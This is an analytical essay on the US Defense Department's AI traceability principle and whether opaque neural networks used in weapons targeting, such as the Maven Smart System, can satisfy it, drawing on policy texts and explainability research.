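# The US Defense Department's traceability principle and reliance on opaque AI in weapons and targeting

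## The principle and the systems it applies to

In February 2020 the US Department of Defense, now also called the Department of War, adopted five ethical principles for artificial intelligence. One of them requires the department's AI to be "traceable", which roughly means that the people who deal with a system should understand it and an auditor should be able to check how its developers built it. Many of the systems the department now uses are neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples. Neither operators nor developers can follow how these programs get from input to output.

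Suppose a drone is filming a road at the edge of a town. An image model, a neural network for identifying military objects, marks a parked truck as a missile launcher. An analyst looks at the marked frame and agrees. A commander approves a strike, and the truck turns out to be civilian. An investigator can later find out which company supplied the model, which images it was trained on, and who confirmed the label and when. But there may be nobody at the department or the company who can explain why the model labelled that truck a launcher.

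The case is invented, but *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reports a similar one from Syria in 2019. In that account, the department's Maven software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, the ground commander called in an attack, and two men died.

### The five principles

In 2018, the Defense Secretary asked the Defense Innovation Board, an independent panel of outside advisers then chaired by former Google head Eric Schmidt, to propose principles for military AI (Klare 2019, *Pentagon Board Issues AI Guidelines*). The Board spent 15 months on the work, consulted more than 100 experts, and tested its draft in a classified session and a tabletop exercise. It unanimously approved the draft on 31 October 2019. The Defense Innovation Board's *Open Meeting Minutes* (2019) record a discussion that day about whether a system must have an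 off switch, but no debate about traceability. Defense Secretary Mark Esper adopted the principles, in altered wording, on 21 February 2020, and the department announced them three days later.

The adopted text appears in the U.S. Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence*. Besides "traceable", the principles are these:

- "Responsible": personnel exercise appropriate judgment and care, and remain responsible for developing, deploying and using AI.
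- "Equitable": the department takes deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias.
- "Reliable": each system has explicit, well-defined uses, and the department tests it for those uses throughout its life.
- "Governable": a system can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and there is a way to shut it down if it misbehaves.

The principles cover both combat and non-combat work. In *Implementing Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Department of Defense* (2021), the Deputy Secretary reaffirmed them for AI "of any scale", including autonomous systems that use AI. They remain the department's stated policy, but Eisner (2026) reports in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* that officials concede projects do not always follow the guidance closely.

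### The traceability principle, clause by clause

Under the adopted text, the department will develop and deploy its AI so that "relevant personnel possess an appropriate understanding" of the technology, the development process and "operational methods". The development process includes how engineers chose the data, trained the model and tested it. "Operational methods" presumably means how a unit works with the system, such as what an analyst has to check before confirming a label and what happens after the analyst confirms it.

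The rest of the clause calls for transparent and auditable methodologies, data sources, and "design procedure and documentation". An auditor in the truck case could therefore expect to find out where the training images came from, who labelled them, how the engineers tested the model and what they wrote down. All of this concerns how the system was made, not why it produced a particular output. Someone who wants the principle to cover that reason has to rely on the word "technology" and argue that a person who cannot say why the model labelled the truck a launcher does not understand the technology. Whether the argument works depends on which sense of "traceable" applies.

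The 2020 announcement includes the phrase "including with transparent and auditable methodologies", but the 2021 memorandum omits the "with". The 2020 wording makes transparency a condition on how the department develops and deploys its AI, while the 2021 wording puts transparent methods among the things that personnel are supposed to understand. The practical difference is probably slight, since records have to exist before anyone can understand or audit them.

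### What changed from the draft

In the corresponding sentence of its October 2019 draft, *AI Principles*, the Defense Innovation Board wrote that the department's "AI engineering discipline should be sufficiently advanced" for "technical experts" to have an appropriate understanding of its systems. The department changed "technical experts" to "relevant personnel". Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who then directed the department's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, cited this change as a place where the department had gone further than its advisers, according to Navy Times' *The Pentagon now has 5 principles for artificial intelligence* (2020). Shanahan attributed most of the other differences to lawyers and maintained that the department's text kept the draft's "spirit and intent".

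Shanahan had a point about traceability. The draft wording is satisfied if the engineers who built the image model understand it, even if the analyst and the commander do not. The adopted wording can also cover the analyst, the commander and the legal adviser. It applies the standard to each AI capability the department fields, whereas the draft applied it to the general state of an engineering discipline. Under the adopted wording, having excellent engineers would not excuse giving an analyst a system that the analyst does not understand.

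However, the department could faithfully follow the broader wording while giving more people less understanding each. "Technical experts" is a fairly definite group, and one would expect them to understand a great deal. "Relevant personnel" means whoever the department considers relevant, and the understanding appropriate for a commander with forty decisions to make that day may be quite thin.

Another change is relevant to the truck. The draft would have kept human beings responsible for the development, deployment, use and "outcomes" of AI systems, but the adopted "responsible" principle omits outcomes.

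The final text kept the word "appropriate" from the draft. PBS's *Pentagon adopts new ethical principles for using AI in war* reports that Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who studies AI in warfare, objected that the word "is open to a lot of interpretations" and worried that the exercise was partly "ethics-washing". Shanahan answered that the wording is deliberately broad because technology changes and specific restrictions go out of date. In *If It's Not Ethical, They Won’t Field It* (2020), he also accepted that someone would still have to turn the principles into "implementation guidance".

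The supporting document to the Defense Innovation Board's *AI Principles* defends the word "appropriate" by borrowing from a statement US diplomats made in 2016 about autonomous weapons. They had called for "appropriate" human judgment over the use of force, and explained that the right level varies with the weapon's function, the operator's controls, how close civilians are, and the mission. The Board reasons that uses of AI vary just as widely. That is a fair point, since nobody needs to understand a spare-parts forecast as well as a targeting model. But a standard that varies with the stakes can still set a minimum, and the principle sets none. It does not specify whether an analyst must know why the model marked a particular truck, how often the model is wrong about trucks, or only how to operate the system.

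### Why the Board wanted traceability

The supporting document gives several reasons. The Defense Innovation Board chose the word "traceable" to match the AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, which the United States had approved in May 2019. The Board also considers traceability good software practice as defence software grows more complex. Finally, it argues that commanders and operators need adequate information about a system's behaviour, training and awareness of the situation before anyone can hold them responsible for using it. It compares this with consent, which has to be voluntary, intentional and informed. A commander who approves a strike without the relevant information does not meet the last condition. On this argument, the people who decide must understand the system, which is roughly what the final wording says. Elsewhere in the document,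 the Board writes that commanders, operators and legal advisers all need an appropriate understanding of the technology under their authority, so its draft principle was narrower than its reasoning.

The Board suggests ways to achieve traceability during both development and deployment. During development, it says, the department should obtain the design documents and data sources. It recommends "datasheets", standard forms on which the creators of a dataset record what it contains, what population it samples, how they collected, cleaned and labelled it, and what uses they intended. A datasheet for the image model might have shown that its training set held very few civilian trucks of the local type.

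The Board suggests testing fielded systems with hypothetical cases from time to time to check for bias, brittleness, and whether conditions have drifted from those in training. It also suggests reviewing each deployment afterward and logging who used the system and for what purpose. The logs would help catch "off-label use", the use of a system for a job it wasn't designed for. The Board admits that small devices at the front may lack the storage for all this.

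In its discussion of traceability, the Board does not ask for an account of why a model produced a given output. It was aware of this "black box" problem, which its shorter document defines in a footnote as people's inability to understand how an AI system reaches a particular conclusion. That document proposes research on the problem in a recommendation about making AI results reproducible. The supporting document discusses explainability, the capacity of a system or an added tool to give people usable reasons for an output, under "reliable" and not under traceability, the principle later readers most naturally connect with it. It presents explainability as something that "may" be needed and as one possible route to verification. It says the level of explainability or assurance should rise with the stakes, from perhaps none where no life or property is at risk to a higher level where lives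 are. A targeting model falls at the high end of that scale.

### Hand-written rules and trained networks

When a person writes a program by hand, the reasons for its outputs are in the code. To find launchers in photographs, a programmer might write a rule that labels an object a launcher if it is longer than nine metres, has at least eight wheels and carries a tube on its back. If the program mislabels a truck as a launcher, anyone who reads code can see which conditions the truck met. The Board counts such "expert systems" as AI, and the department has used AI in this broad sense for some 40 years. Expert systems are easy to trace, but they were brittle, and encoding the knowledge by hand took an enormous amount of labour.

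A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic and contains no such conditions. The image goes in as a grid of numbers that give the brightness and colour of each point. Each unit in the network's first layer multiplies those numbers by its own weights, adds up the products, and passes the sum through a simple function (a common one turns negative sums into zero). The units in the next layer do the same to the results with their own weights, and so on until the last layer produces a score for each possible label, such as 0.93 for "launcher" and 0.05 for "truck".

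The weights start out random. In training, engineers run the network on many images that people have labelled, measure how far its scores are from the right answers, and have a computer shift every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After enough rounds the scores are mostly right, at least on images that resemble the training set. The engineers choose the layout of the network, the images and the training procedure, but the weights are set by training. There may be millions of them, and in general no single weight stands for a tube or a wheel.

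So an engineer can print every number that went into the truck's score and still be unable to say which features of the truck produced it. A folded tarpaulin may have produced the same pattern as a launch tube, or the truck may have stood beside trees, as most of the launchers in the training images did. A system is called opaque when the people who need to follow how it gets from input to output cannot do so. Opacity matters more because the errors can be strange. The Board's supporting document mentions image classifiers that confuse a turtle with a rifle, which even a small child would not do, and notes that the cause of such mistakes may be unclear.

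### From target recognition to autonomous weapons

The principle applies to all of the department's AI. *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by GAO, the US Congress's audit agency, counts 378 uses as of February 2026. For any system used in weapons and targeting, it is useful to ask how much happens between its output and a strike.

Target recognition still leaves people with a lot to decide. A target recognition model finds and labels objects in imagery, as the model in the truck case does. Related models look for changes instead of objects. Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain* describes a fictional strike, drawing on technology now in use, in which algorithms scan satellite images for anomalies and flag unmarked trucks that come and go at a disused building. Both kinds of model produce a mark on an image, and somebody still has to decide what to do about it.

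A decision-support system is software that finds, ranks or recommends, and leaves the decision to a person. The department's main example is the Maven Smart System, which Palantir supplies. It grew out of Project Maven, which the department launched in 2017 because its drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. "Maven" strictly refers to the whole programme, including its target-recognition models, while the Maven Smart System is the platform on which people see and use the results.

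CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes how users find and strike targets with the platform. Maven brings drone video, satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and documents together on one map; the version at US Central Command drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Recognition models find possible targets in the video, and each appears in a yellow box on the user's screen. Analysts review and validate the labels. The user can then pick a target. An algorithm proposes and ranks the aircraft or weapons available to hit it, and the user can compare these options by time to strike, distance and fuel. The user orders the strike from the same screen and watches the result. DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) describes a demonstration in which Cameron Stanley, the department's AI chief, narrated the step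 that turns an object on the map into a detection as "Left click, right click, left click". A former senior defence official complained to DefenseScoop that viewers would wrongly conclude that AI was running the war in the Middle East.

The system makes targeting much faster. CSIS cites an assessment of exercises in 2023 and 2024 in which an Army corps targeting cell of about 20 people matched the performance of an Iraq war cell of more than 2,000. In the first 24 hours of the 2026 war in Iran, the system helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets, about ten times what had been possible before. CSIS adds that this speed need not reduce rigour or quality of judgment. The figures don't support that claim, because they measure time, staff and volume, and none measures how often targets were wrong.

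In Maven, the truck's label would be the first of several machine outputs that the commander relies on, and the ranking of weapons would be based on it. Language-model assistants can add further outputs. A language model is also a neural network, but it is trained on vast amounts of text, and it answers questions and drafts documents in ordinary language. According to CSIS, such models in Maven help analysts to interpret an adversary's intent, suggest courses of action, and look for patterns across thousands of detections. An analyst might ask one whether the truck's recent movements fit those of a launcher crew and get back a confidently worded paragraph.

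The principle is harder to apply to these assistants than to a recognition model that the department commissions for one job, because the department can keep that model's training images. A language model comes from a commercial developer (Anthropic's Claude was the first in Maven), which trained it for general use on web pages, books and code. The Board had already noted in 2019 that private firms own most of the data and intellectual property behind modern AI. An auditor would need the developer's cooperation to examine the "data sources" of such a model.

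The department issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, in 2012 and reissued it in January 2023. The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. This definition describes what the weapon does and does not mention AI. The Defense Innovation Board points out that two cancelled American drones of the 1980s, designed to hunt for enemy radars, would have counted as autonomous weapons even though they had no AI. The Navy's Sea Hunter, a vessel for tracking submarines, can carry AI but is unarmed. The traceability principle would cover the Sea Hunter's AI but not the drones. Both the principle and the directive cover a weapon that picks its own targets with a neural network.

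The truck case is decision support by this definition, because an analyst and a commander both act after the model labels the truck and before a missile is fired. How much it differs from an autonomous weapon depends on what they do. The Board says the difference between "detection" and "selection" is open for discussion, and if the analyst confirms every yellow box without checking it, the model has in effect selected the truck.

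## What "traceable" can mean

An investigator examining the strike on the truck will want to know how the model came into use, what happened that day, and why the model classified the truck as a launcher. People use "traceable" for the ability to answer any of these questions, and a system can be traceable in one sense but much less so in another.

### Process, events and reasoning

Process traceability means being able to follow how people built a system, through its data, design choices, tests, versions and approvals. In the truck case, the investigator would find out which images went into training, who labelled them, how often the model mistook civilian trucks for launchers in testing, and who cleared it for use. *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, Young and colleagues, 2021) grew out of the work of the National Security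 Commission on Artificial Intelligence. It lists what developers should document, including the training and test data, the model's connections to other systems, and the circumstances that require retesting, such as a move to a new setting. A missing retest would matter if the engineers had tested the model on desert images and the town lay in woodland.

Event traceability means being able to reconstruct what a system and its users did on one occasion, from logs and other records. An investigator would want the frame the model received, the score it produced, what was on the analyst's screen, and when the commander approved the strike. It is easy to leave the users' actions out of the log. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) treats an automated decision as a process with technical and organisational parts, and calls for records of both. If the log holds only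 a score of 0.93 and the word "confirmed", nobody can tell whether the analyst compared the truck in the frame with an earlier image or just clicked.

The log also has to record what later software did with the label. Horvitz and colleagues describe a chain in which a classifier feeds a tool that ranks targets, which feeds a tool that matches weapons to them. They warn that such a chain can fail because of how its parts interact, even when no single part has failed.

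Reasoning traceability means being able to explain why a system produced a particular output for a particular input. In this case, the investigator wants to know whether the model reacted to the folded tarpaulin or to the trees. That explanation is hard to recover from a neural network.

Even a log good enough to reproduce a model's output doesn't supply the reasoning behind it. The computer scientist Joshua Kroll argues in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability* (2018) that engineers can always make outputs reproducible, since computers are deterministic machines, and that a system whose outputs nobody can reproduce is a product of poor engineering. If an engineer runs the same version of the model on the same frame and gets 0.93 again, that rules out a corrupted file or a mix-up between versions, but it doesn't explain why the model produced that number.

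Conversely, investigators can trace a fault through the code and still have to explain the decisions behind it. Kroll (2020), in *Accountability in Computer Systems*, recounts the loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket in June 1996. Thirty-seven seconds after launch, a routine crashed when it tried to convert a 64-bit number into a 16-bit format that was too small for it. The backup and main computers were running the same code, so both failed. The guidance software then treated bad data as a real deviation and swung the nozzles as far as they would go, and the rocket broke up. People had written this program by hand, and investigators could trace the fault to a single conversion, but they still had to explain why that conversion had no protection. Engineers had left it out for efficiency on the earlier Ariane 4, and the new project reused the code. The inquiry board said the decision to keep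 the routine running after liftoff "was not analysed or fully understood". That finding concerns the development process, and investigators could not have reached it by examining the arithmetic alone.

Even a true account of a model's reasoning may mislead without the history of its data. Kroll gives the example of models that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die, although doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. The hospital had sent these patients straight to intensive care, where they did better. Someone who knew only that a model had given a patient a low risk score because of asthma might have sent the patient home. In the truck example, the model's reason was that the truck stood beside trees, but an engineer who wants to fix the model also needs to know that most of the launchers in the training images stood beside trees.

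### Traceability and its neighbours

Engineers used the word "traceability" before policymakers did, and gave it a more exact meaning. *From Traceability to Justifiability* quotes an international software standard that defines it as the degree to which one can establish relationships between items such as requirements, system elements and tests. *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes a trace in aviation software as a link between a piece of source code and the requirement that justifies it. The hand-written launcher program from the previous section could be traced this way, because the line that checks for eight wheels goes back to a written requirement about wheels, but a trained network has no such line.

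*Adapting SQuaRE for Quality Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2019) distinguishes the policy sense of "traceable" from the engineering sense. Engineers kept traces so that they could maintain the software, whereas AI guidelines call for documentation of algorithms and tests so that somebody can answer for decisions. A contractor and a Pentagon lawyer could therefore agree that a system must be traceable but mean different things by it.

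Policy writers do not agree among themselves either. According to *FUTURE-AI* (2021), the European Commission's expert group made traceability one of three components of transparency, alongside explainability and open communication about a system's limits. *From Principles to Practice* (Sun, Miao and colleagues, 2024) lists traceability and transparency as separate aims of the EU's AI Act and discusses explainability under transparency. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) merges traceability with comprehensibility, on the ground that both depend on an organisation knowing what its system does and being able to explain it. The merger makes sense for a company rating its own competence, but it would be a bad idea in the truck case because the department may have excellent records and no explanation.

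Transparency means being open about a system with the people who deal with it. Auditability means that claims about the system can be checked against evidence. A computerised lottery can be transparent without being auditable. Everybody understands how a lottery works, and the operator can publish the code. But, as Kroll notes, the operator can also run the draw a million times in private and announce the run that a friend won. An outsider who sees only the code and the winner cannot detect the fraud, because any random result looks as plausible as any other.

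A system can also be audited without an explanation of any individual output. Kroll cites ProPublica's study of COMPAS, a score that courts use to help decide on bail. The journalists compared scores with what people later did and found that the system wrongly rated black arrestees high-risk nearly twice as often as white arrestees. They needed inputs, outputs and outcomes, but not the reason for any one person's score. The department could audit the image model the same way, by running it on images of a few thousand vehicles whose identity is already known.

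Explainability, the capacity to give people usable reasons, does not guarantee a record of those reasons. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025), a white paper by the German sensor manufacturer HENSOLDT and the research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, gives the example of a submarine crew looking at a fishing boat through a periscope. The model cannot clearly classify the boat as "military" or "civilian". A heatmap, which colours the parts of the image that most affected the score, shows that the boat's harpoon moved the score towards "military". The officer can see that this is a mistake, but if the software does not save the heatmap, nobody will be able to show later what the officer was looking at.

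Interpretability is the study of a model's internal workings to find out what computation produced an output. A researcher might spend a month establishing that a group of units in the truck model responds to long cylinders. That would be an achievement in interpretability, but it would not give the analyst a reason they could use when making a decision.

*From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026) distinguishes a trace from a justification, which depends on whether the evidence available at the time warranted the step. Good records can hide this distinction. For example, a log may let an investigator follow every step from the frame to the missile. If it also shows that the analyst confirmed the label 0.8 seconds after it appeared, it is good evidence that the confirmation was worthless.

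### Kroll on what tracing is for

Kroll works at the Naval Postgraduate School, a Navy university, though his chapter carries the usual note that the views are his own. His *Outlining Traceability* (2021) treats traceability as a way of putting accountability into practice in computing systems. It surveys AI principles and other policy documents from around the world, derives a set of software requirements from them, and finds that the available tools do not yet meet all of those requirements. It defines tracing a system as finding out how it worked, how its makers built it and for what purpose, and the answers together should explain its behavior.

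Traceability involves records of how people built the system and records of what it did mechanically. Kroll adds that both must connect to the goals of whoever governs the system. Stored scores and timestamps do not make that connection, so the investigator also needs to know what the department wanted the image model for and who decided that it was good enough.

Kroll's 2020 chapter gives more detail on which records to keep. It advises first settling who answers to whom, and for what. If the contractor answers to the department for how often the model mislabels civilian vehicles, somebody has to keep the test results. If the commander answers to a superior for approving the strike, somebody has to keep what the commander saw. The records must also describe what really happened, and nobody must be able to alter them between the event and the review. Both the reviewer and those who rely on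 the reviewer must be able to confirm that the records meet these conditions. Cryptography can help by making later changes detectable. Good records don't guarantee accountability, since an authority can ignore them. After the Ariane loss, the inquiry spread responsibility over several functions in the programme, and no individual or team was directly accountable.

In the 2018 paper, Kroll argues that policy should bring out the assumptions and choices behind a system, and the grounds on which somebody judged it adequate, rather than require records to include a reason for each output. Every fielded system has such grounds, because somebody decided to field it, and Kroll thinks that calling a system inscrutable excuses that person too easily. He compares software with a bureaucracy, where we don't ask officials for an account of their neurons and would find one useless. He is also wary of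 explanations themselves. A system that explains its outputs will explain its wrong ones too, and a plausible explanation may make a wrong answer more convincing, since people already tend to believe machines.

This argument is persuasive about the department but less so about the analyst. Suppose the adequacy records show that the model is right about 97 vehicles in 100 under conditions like these. That justifies using the model for something and gives the commander a rough idea of how much weight to put on a label, but it doesn't help anyone find out whether the model has mislabeled this particular truck. Kroll could fairly reply that a second image, or a call to someone who knows the road, would settle that better than an account of the model's internal workings, though this reply depends on there being time for the call.

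The later definition requires an explanation of behaviour, which is consistent with the 2018 paper if the behaviour to be explained is a pattern. For example, the design records can show that the model confuses covered trucks with launchers because the training set had few covered trucks. Kroll's kind of tracing need not explain why one truck scored 0.93 and the one behind it 0.41.

### What the Pentagon's sentence demands

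People disagree about whether the department's principle requires reasoning traceability. On the narrow reading, the department only has to keep good records and train its people, and an opaque model can comply if the department does both. On the wide reading, the people who use a system must also understand how it arrived at a result.

HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB take the wide view. They say that a human user must be able to understand both the result and the process by which the system derived it, and they trace this requirement partly to the US principle. They also want monitoring, auditing and logging, so their version of traceability includes nearly everything in the narrow reading.

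It is less demanding than it first sounds, however. The white paper concedes that explanation tools work "only to a certain level", and that making a system transparent is highly challenging when it has many layers, some learned and some rule-based. It calls explanations and plausibility checks important steps towards transparent systems. An officer who sees the harpoon light up has grounds to doubt a label, but is still far from being able to follow the computation.

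*Responsible AI* (2022), a training deck from the Software Engineering Institute, leans the other way, though not consistently. The institute is a research centre at Carnegie Mellon University that the department funds, and the deck carries a warning that it is not official policy. Its review slide summarises the principle as transparent methodologies, data transparency, auditability and clear documentation, which is the narrow reading almost word for word. But another slide urges staff to challenge anyone who describes a system as "unknowable" or "opaque", and a third includes providing a rationale for decisions and recommendations.

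Horvitz and colleagues take an intermediate position. They imagine a soldier whose use of an AI-enabled weapon leads to a violation of the law of war. They say an investigating body or military tribunal should be able to re-create what happened from audit trails and other documentation. This is event traceability, and an opaque model can have it. They add that overseers must be able to understand what in the system caused the outcome. A log could partly meet that demand by showing that the error began in the image model rather than in the tool that ranked the weapons.

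Their notes on auditing go further, giving the example of a log that records a system's classifications and "why they were taken", including the internal states that mattered in the chain of inferences. This is easy for a hand-written program, since the log can list which rules applied. The software could also store the truck model's internal states, but they would be a very long list of numbers, and a tribunal could not tell from them what role the tarpaulin played. The paper discusses tools for explanation mostly under a separate heading, on how people and AI work together, and says that the explanation people need depends on who they are and how much time they have. It also mentions two drawbacks of thorough tracing: the storage and bandwidth it uses, and the danger that an adversary who gets into the audit interfaces will learn how the algorithm works and how to attack it.

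So far, the principle's wording favors the narrow reading. The records it lists all concern how people make and run a system. The sentence does not mention outputs, results or decisions, and it does not contain the word "explainable".

But the sentence is mainly about what people understand, not what records exist. It requires that relevant personnel "possess an appropriate understanding", so datasheets and test reports alone would not satisfy it, since personnel might never read them. The analyst has to know, for example, how often the model is wrong about covered trucks and what to check before confirming a label.

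The sentence also does not mention logs of what happened on a given day. The Board recommended such logs, and one can derive them from "auditable methodologies" or "operational methods", but a literal reader could say that the sentence covers only process traceability. Horvitz and colleagues write that their practices are consistent with the principle and support it, which is a weaker claim than saying that the principle requires them.

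The wide reading has to base its demand on the word "technology" or the word "appropriate". The argument from "technology" is not very strong. A mechanic can understand diesel engines without knowing why a particular one stalled. The comparison makes the truck model seem somewhat better understood than it is, because the mechanic could take the engine apart and find out, whereas the engineers cannot do this with the model. Still, the sentence refers to understanding the technology, not each thing it does.

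The word "appropriate" better supports the wide reading. If the appropriate amount of understanding rises with the stakes, then a person about to approve a killing might need to know why the model picked this target. The wording allows this interpretation but doesn't require it, and the department decides what is appropriate. If every user had to be able to follow how a result came about, the department could hardly have fielded an image-recognition network at all, and it had been running Project Maven for nearly three years when it adopted the principle. Institutions sometimes adopt standards they fail to meet, so this isn't decisive, but it makes the wide reading an unlikely account of what the department meant.

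The narrow reading therefore fits the text better, as long as it includes the requirement that people understand the system's limits. An opaque model can comply with the principle. The wide reading is more plausible as a view of what a targeting principle ought to say, and HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB present their list as their own synthesis. Their summary of the US principle repeats the draft's phrase "technical experts", which would not entitle the periscope officer to any understanding of the system.

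### NATO, British and UN wordings

The "Explainability and Traceability" principle in NATO's 2021 AI strategy is worded much like the American one, although its heading seems to support the wide reading. Under the principle, AI applications should be appropriately understandable and transparent. The text also refers to review methodologies, sources and procedures, as well as verification and validation by NATO or its members. An opaque model with a good test record could probably meet this standard.

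The UN talks on autonomous weapons have produced less on this question that all sides accept. The eleven guiding principles that the participating states endorsed in 2019 keep humans responsible for decisions on the use of weapons and call for a responsible chain of human command and control. They mention neither traceability nor explainability. A state could accept all eleven and keep no record of why, or even whether, an analyst agreed with a machine. (Philosophers who write about human control over weapons have a "tracing" condition too, but it concerns whether an outcome leads back to a person with the right moral understanding, and not whether there are records.)

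The British wording comes closest to the wide reading. The Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, calls its principle "understanding" and requires relevant individuals to appropriately understand AI-enabled systems and their outputs. Under the policy, designers should also build in the means of understanding from the start. Because the principle explicitly includes outputs, it covers the label on the truck without relying on a broad definition of "technology". A British analyst who could not say anything about why the model had labelled the truck that way would at least arguably fall short of the requirement.

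But the ministry acknowledges in its commentary on the principle that some machine-learning systems are black boxes and hard to explain fully. In such cases it insists on an audit of either the system or its outputs, to a level that satisfies the people formally responsible for the system. ProPublica's study of COMPAS was an audit of outputs. Such an audit can show how often a model is wrong about trucks, but not what the model based its output on for a particular truck.

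## Why a neural network's reasoning is hard to trace

Several obstacles make it hard for an investigator to learn why the network gave the truck its label. Only some of them would disappear if a company opened its files.

### Secrecy, expertise and scale

In *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016), the sociologist Jenna Burrell gave three reasons why machine-learning systems are opaque. Companies and states keep them secret, most people lack the expertise to read them, and the scale and nature of learned models prevent even experts from understanding them.

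Each source of opacity calls for a different remedy. If the company that built the truck model won't release its weights, a contract or a court could force it to. If the analyst can't read code, the department can hire someone who can. But neither remedy helps with scale, since even an engineer who has every file can't tell from the weights why the model gave a particular score.

A neural network's reasoning is hard to trace only partly because of its size. The software in a fighter aircraft runs to millions of lines, but its programmers wrote each line to do something. Burrell gives the example of a small neural network that learned to recognise handwritten digits. Its units respond to patterns that do not match any stroke or loop a person would name, such as the two loops of an 8. Training rewards a low error rate and does nothing to steer the network towards the concepts people use.

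Philosophers were already discussing a similar problem in computer simulations. Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements". These are roughly the steps that matter to whether to believe the result. The process is essentially opaque to that person if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all.

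On this definition, a process is opaque to a particular person at a particular time. The truck model could be opaque to the analyst but not to a specialist, or opaque in 2026 but not in 2030. Opacity also depends heavily on which elements count as relevant. If they include every one of the millions of multiplications behind the score, the model is essentially opaque to all human beings, because nobody can check them all by hand. The same is true of a weather forecast. If the relevant elements are more like "there is a cylinder on the roof", somebody might come to know them all.

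Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg's example of a computer that follows every molecule in a glass of water. It would produce a mountain of tape in which nobody could recognise the turbulence. Physicists already have the concept of turbulence, but researchers studying the truck model first have to discover its higher-level concepts, if it has any.

In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, Wood and Rebera (2026) distinguish opacity in practice from opacity in principle. A system is opaque in practice when people could understand it but lack the skill or the time, for instance because it has too many connections to examine. It is opaque in principle when no human, including its developers, can understand it. They hold that nearly all systems trained on large datasets are opaque in both ways.

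The claim that some systems can't be understood even in principle seems too strong. The examples include systems whose mathematics nobody knows yet and systems whose layers have no meaning that people can identify. More research could change either, and some of this has changed since 2025. The other example, a system that rewrites its own program while running, might be harder to deal with, but it doesn't describe the truck model, whose weights stay fixed between updates.

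Alvarado (2021) argues in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity* that some opacity in machine learning does not come from the limits of the people involved, which is a better reason for pessimism. The truck model's score, for example, could be the sum of thousands of small influences, none of which matters much alone. There would then be no short, true answer to whether the tarpaulin or the trees produced the score, and more skilled engineers would not find one.

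### What military use adds

Classification is a strong form of the secrecy that Burrell describes. The company's engineers may lack the clearance to see the frame that fooled their model, and the analyst may lack the clearance to know which sensors supplied the training images. The vendor may also keep the weights, which many explanation tools need. With a language-model assistant, the developer has the weights and the best tools for examining them, while the department has the classified conversation. To explain one of the assistant's answers from the model's internal workings, somebody would need the weights, the tools and the conversation together.

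Frequent retraining adds to the problem. Wood and Rebera point out that if engineers retrain a system every few weeks or months, a new version may replace the old one before anyone has finished reviewing it. Suppose that in June the engineers add covered trucks to the training set, and the frame that scored 0.93 in March now scores 0.20. An investigator studying the error needs the March weights, but studying them for a month may reveal little about the model now in use.

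Opacity also makes it harder to set sensible limits on a system's use. A commander who knew that trees caused the model to make errors could forbid its use near woodland. As Wood and Rebera note, users who don't know what mistakes an autonomous weapon could make can't set limits that would prevent those mistakes.

### Heat maps

The oldest family of explanation tools for image models produces heat maps, like the one that showed the periscope officer a harpoon. One way to make one is to cover part of the image with a grey square, run the model again, and note how far the score falls. For example, the truck's score might fall from 0.93 to 0.35 when the square covers the tarpaulin, but only to 0.90 when it covers the trees. Software repeats this for every position of the square and colours each part of the image according to how far the score fell when that part was covered.

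Other methods use calculus. If S is the score for "launcher" and xᵢ is the brightness of one pixel, the size of the slope, |∂S/∂xᵢ|, measures how fast the score would change if that pixel became slightly brighter or darker. A computer can calculate the slopes for all the pixels at once.

These maps can show when a classifier relies on an irrelevant feature. Lapuschkin and colleagues, in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors* (2019), examined an older type of image classifier that was good at recognising horses. Their heat maps highlighted a photographer's tag that appeared in the corner of about a fifth of the horse pictures. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car, the classifier labelled the car a horse.

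But a saliency map can also look right and have little to do with the model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced an image classifier's learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting at the output end. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that reflects its learning should change drastically. Maps made from plain gradients did change, as did those from Grad-CAM, which works from one of the network's late layers. Maps from two other popular methods, guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM, stayed nearly the same after the upper layers had become random.

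The researchers also trained networks on images with shuffled labels, so that there was no real connection between image and label to learn. Again, some of the maps barely changed. They looked convincing because they picked out the edges of objects, which a simple edge detector can do without access to the classifier. An analyst who saw a crisp outline of the truck might conclude that the model had relied on the truck's shape, but the outline would have appeared whatever the model had learned.

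Passing these tests shows that a map depends on the model, but not that the map is accurate. Accuracy is hard to test. If a grey square covers a truck's tarpaulin, the image no longer resembles anything in the training set, so the score may fall because the square is strange and not because the tarpaulin mattered.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) includes this worry in its definition of a faithful explanation. An explanation that assigns importance scores to parts of an input is faithful, relative to a set of interventions and a tolerance ξ, if it satisfies "agreement" and "validity". Agreement requires the scores to predict the effects of the interventions to within ξ. Validity requires that developers trained the model on inputs altered in that way, or otherwise prepared it for them. If the map predicts that covering the tarpaulin lowers the model's score by 0.58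 and the actual drop is 0.57, there is agreement, but there is no validity unless the training data included partly covered images. This suggests that a buyer could ask a contractor to include such images when it trains a recognition model, since it can't easily add them afterwards.

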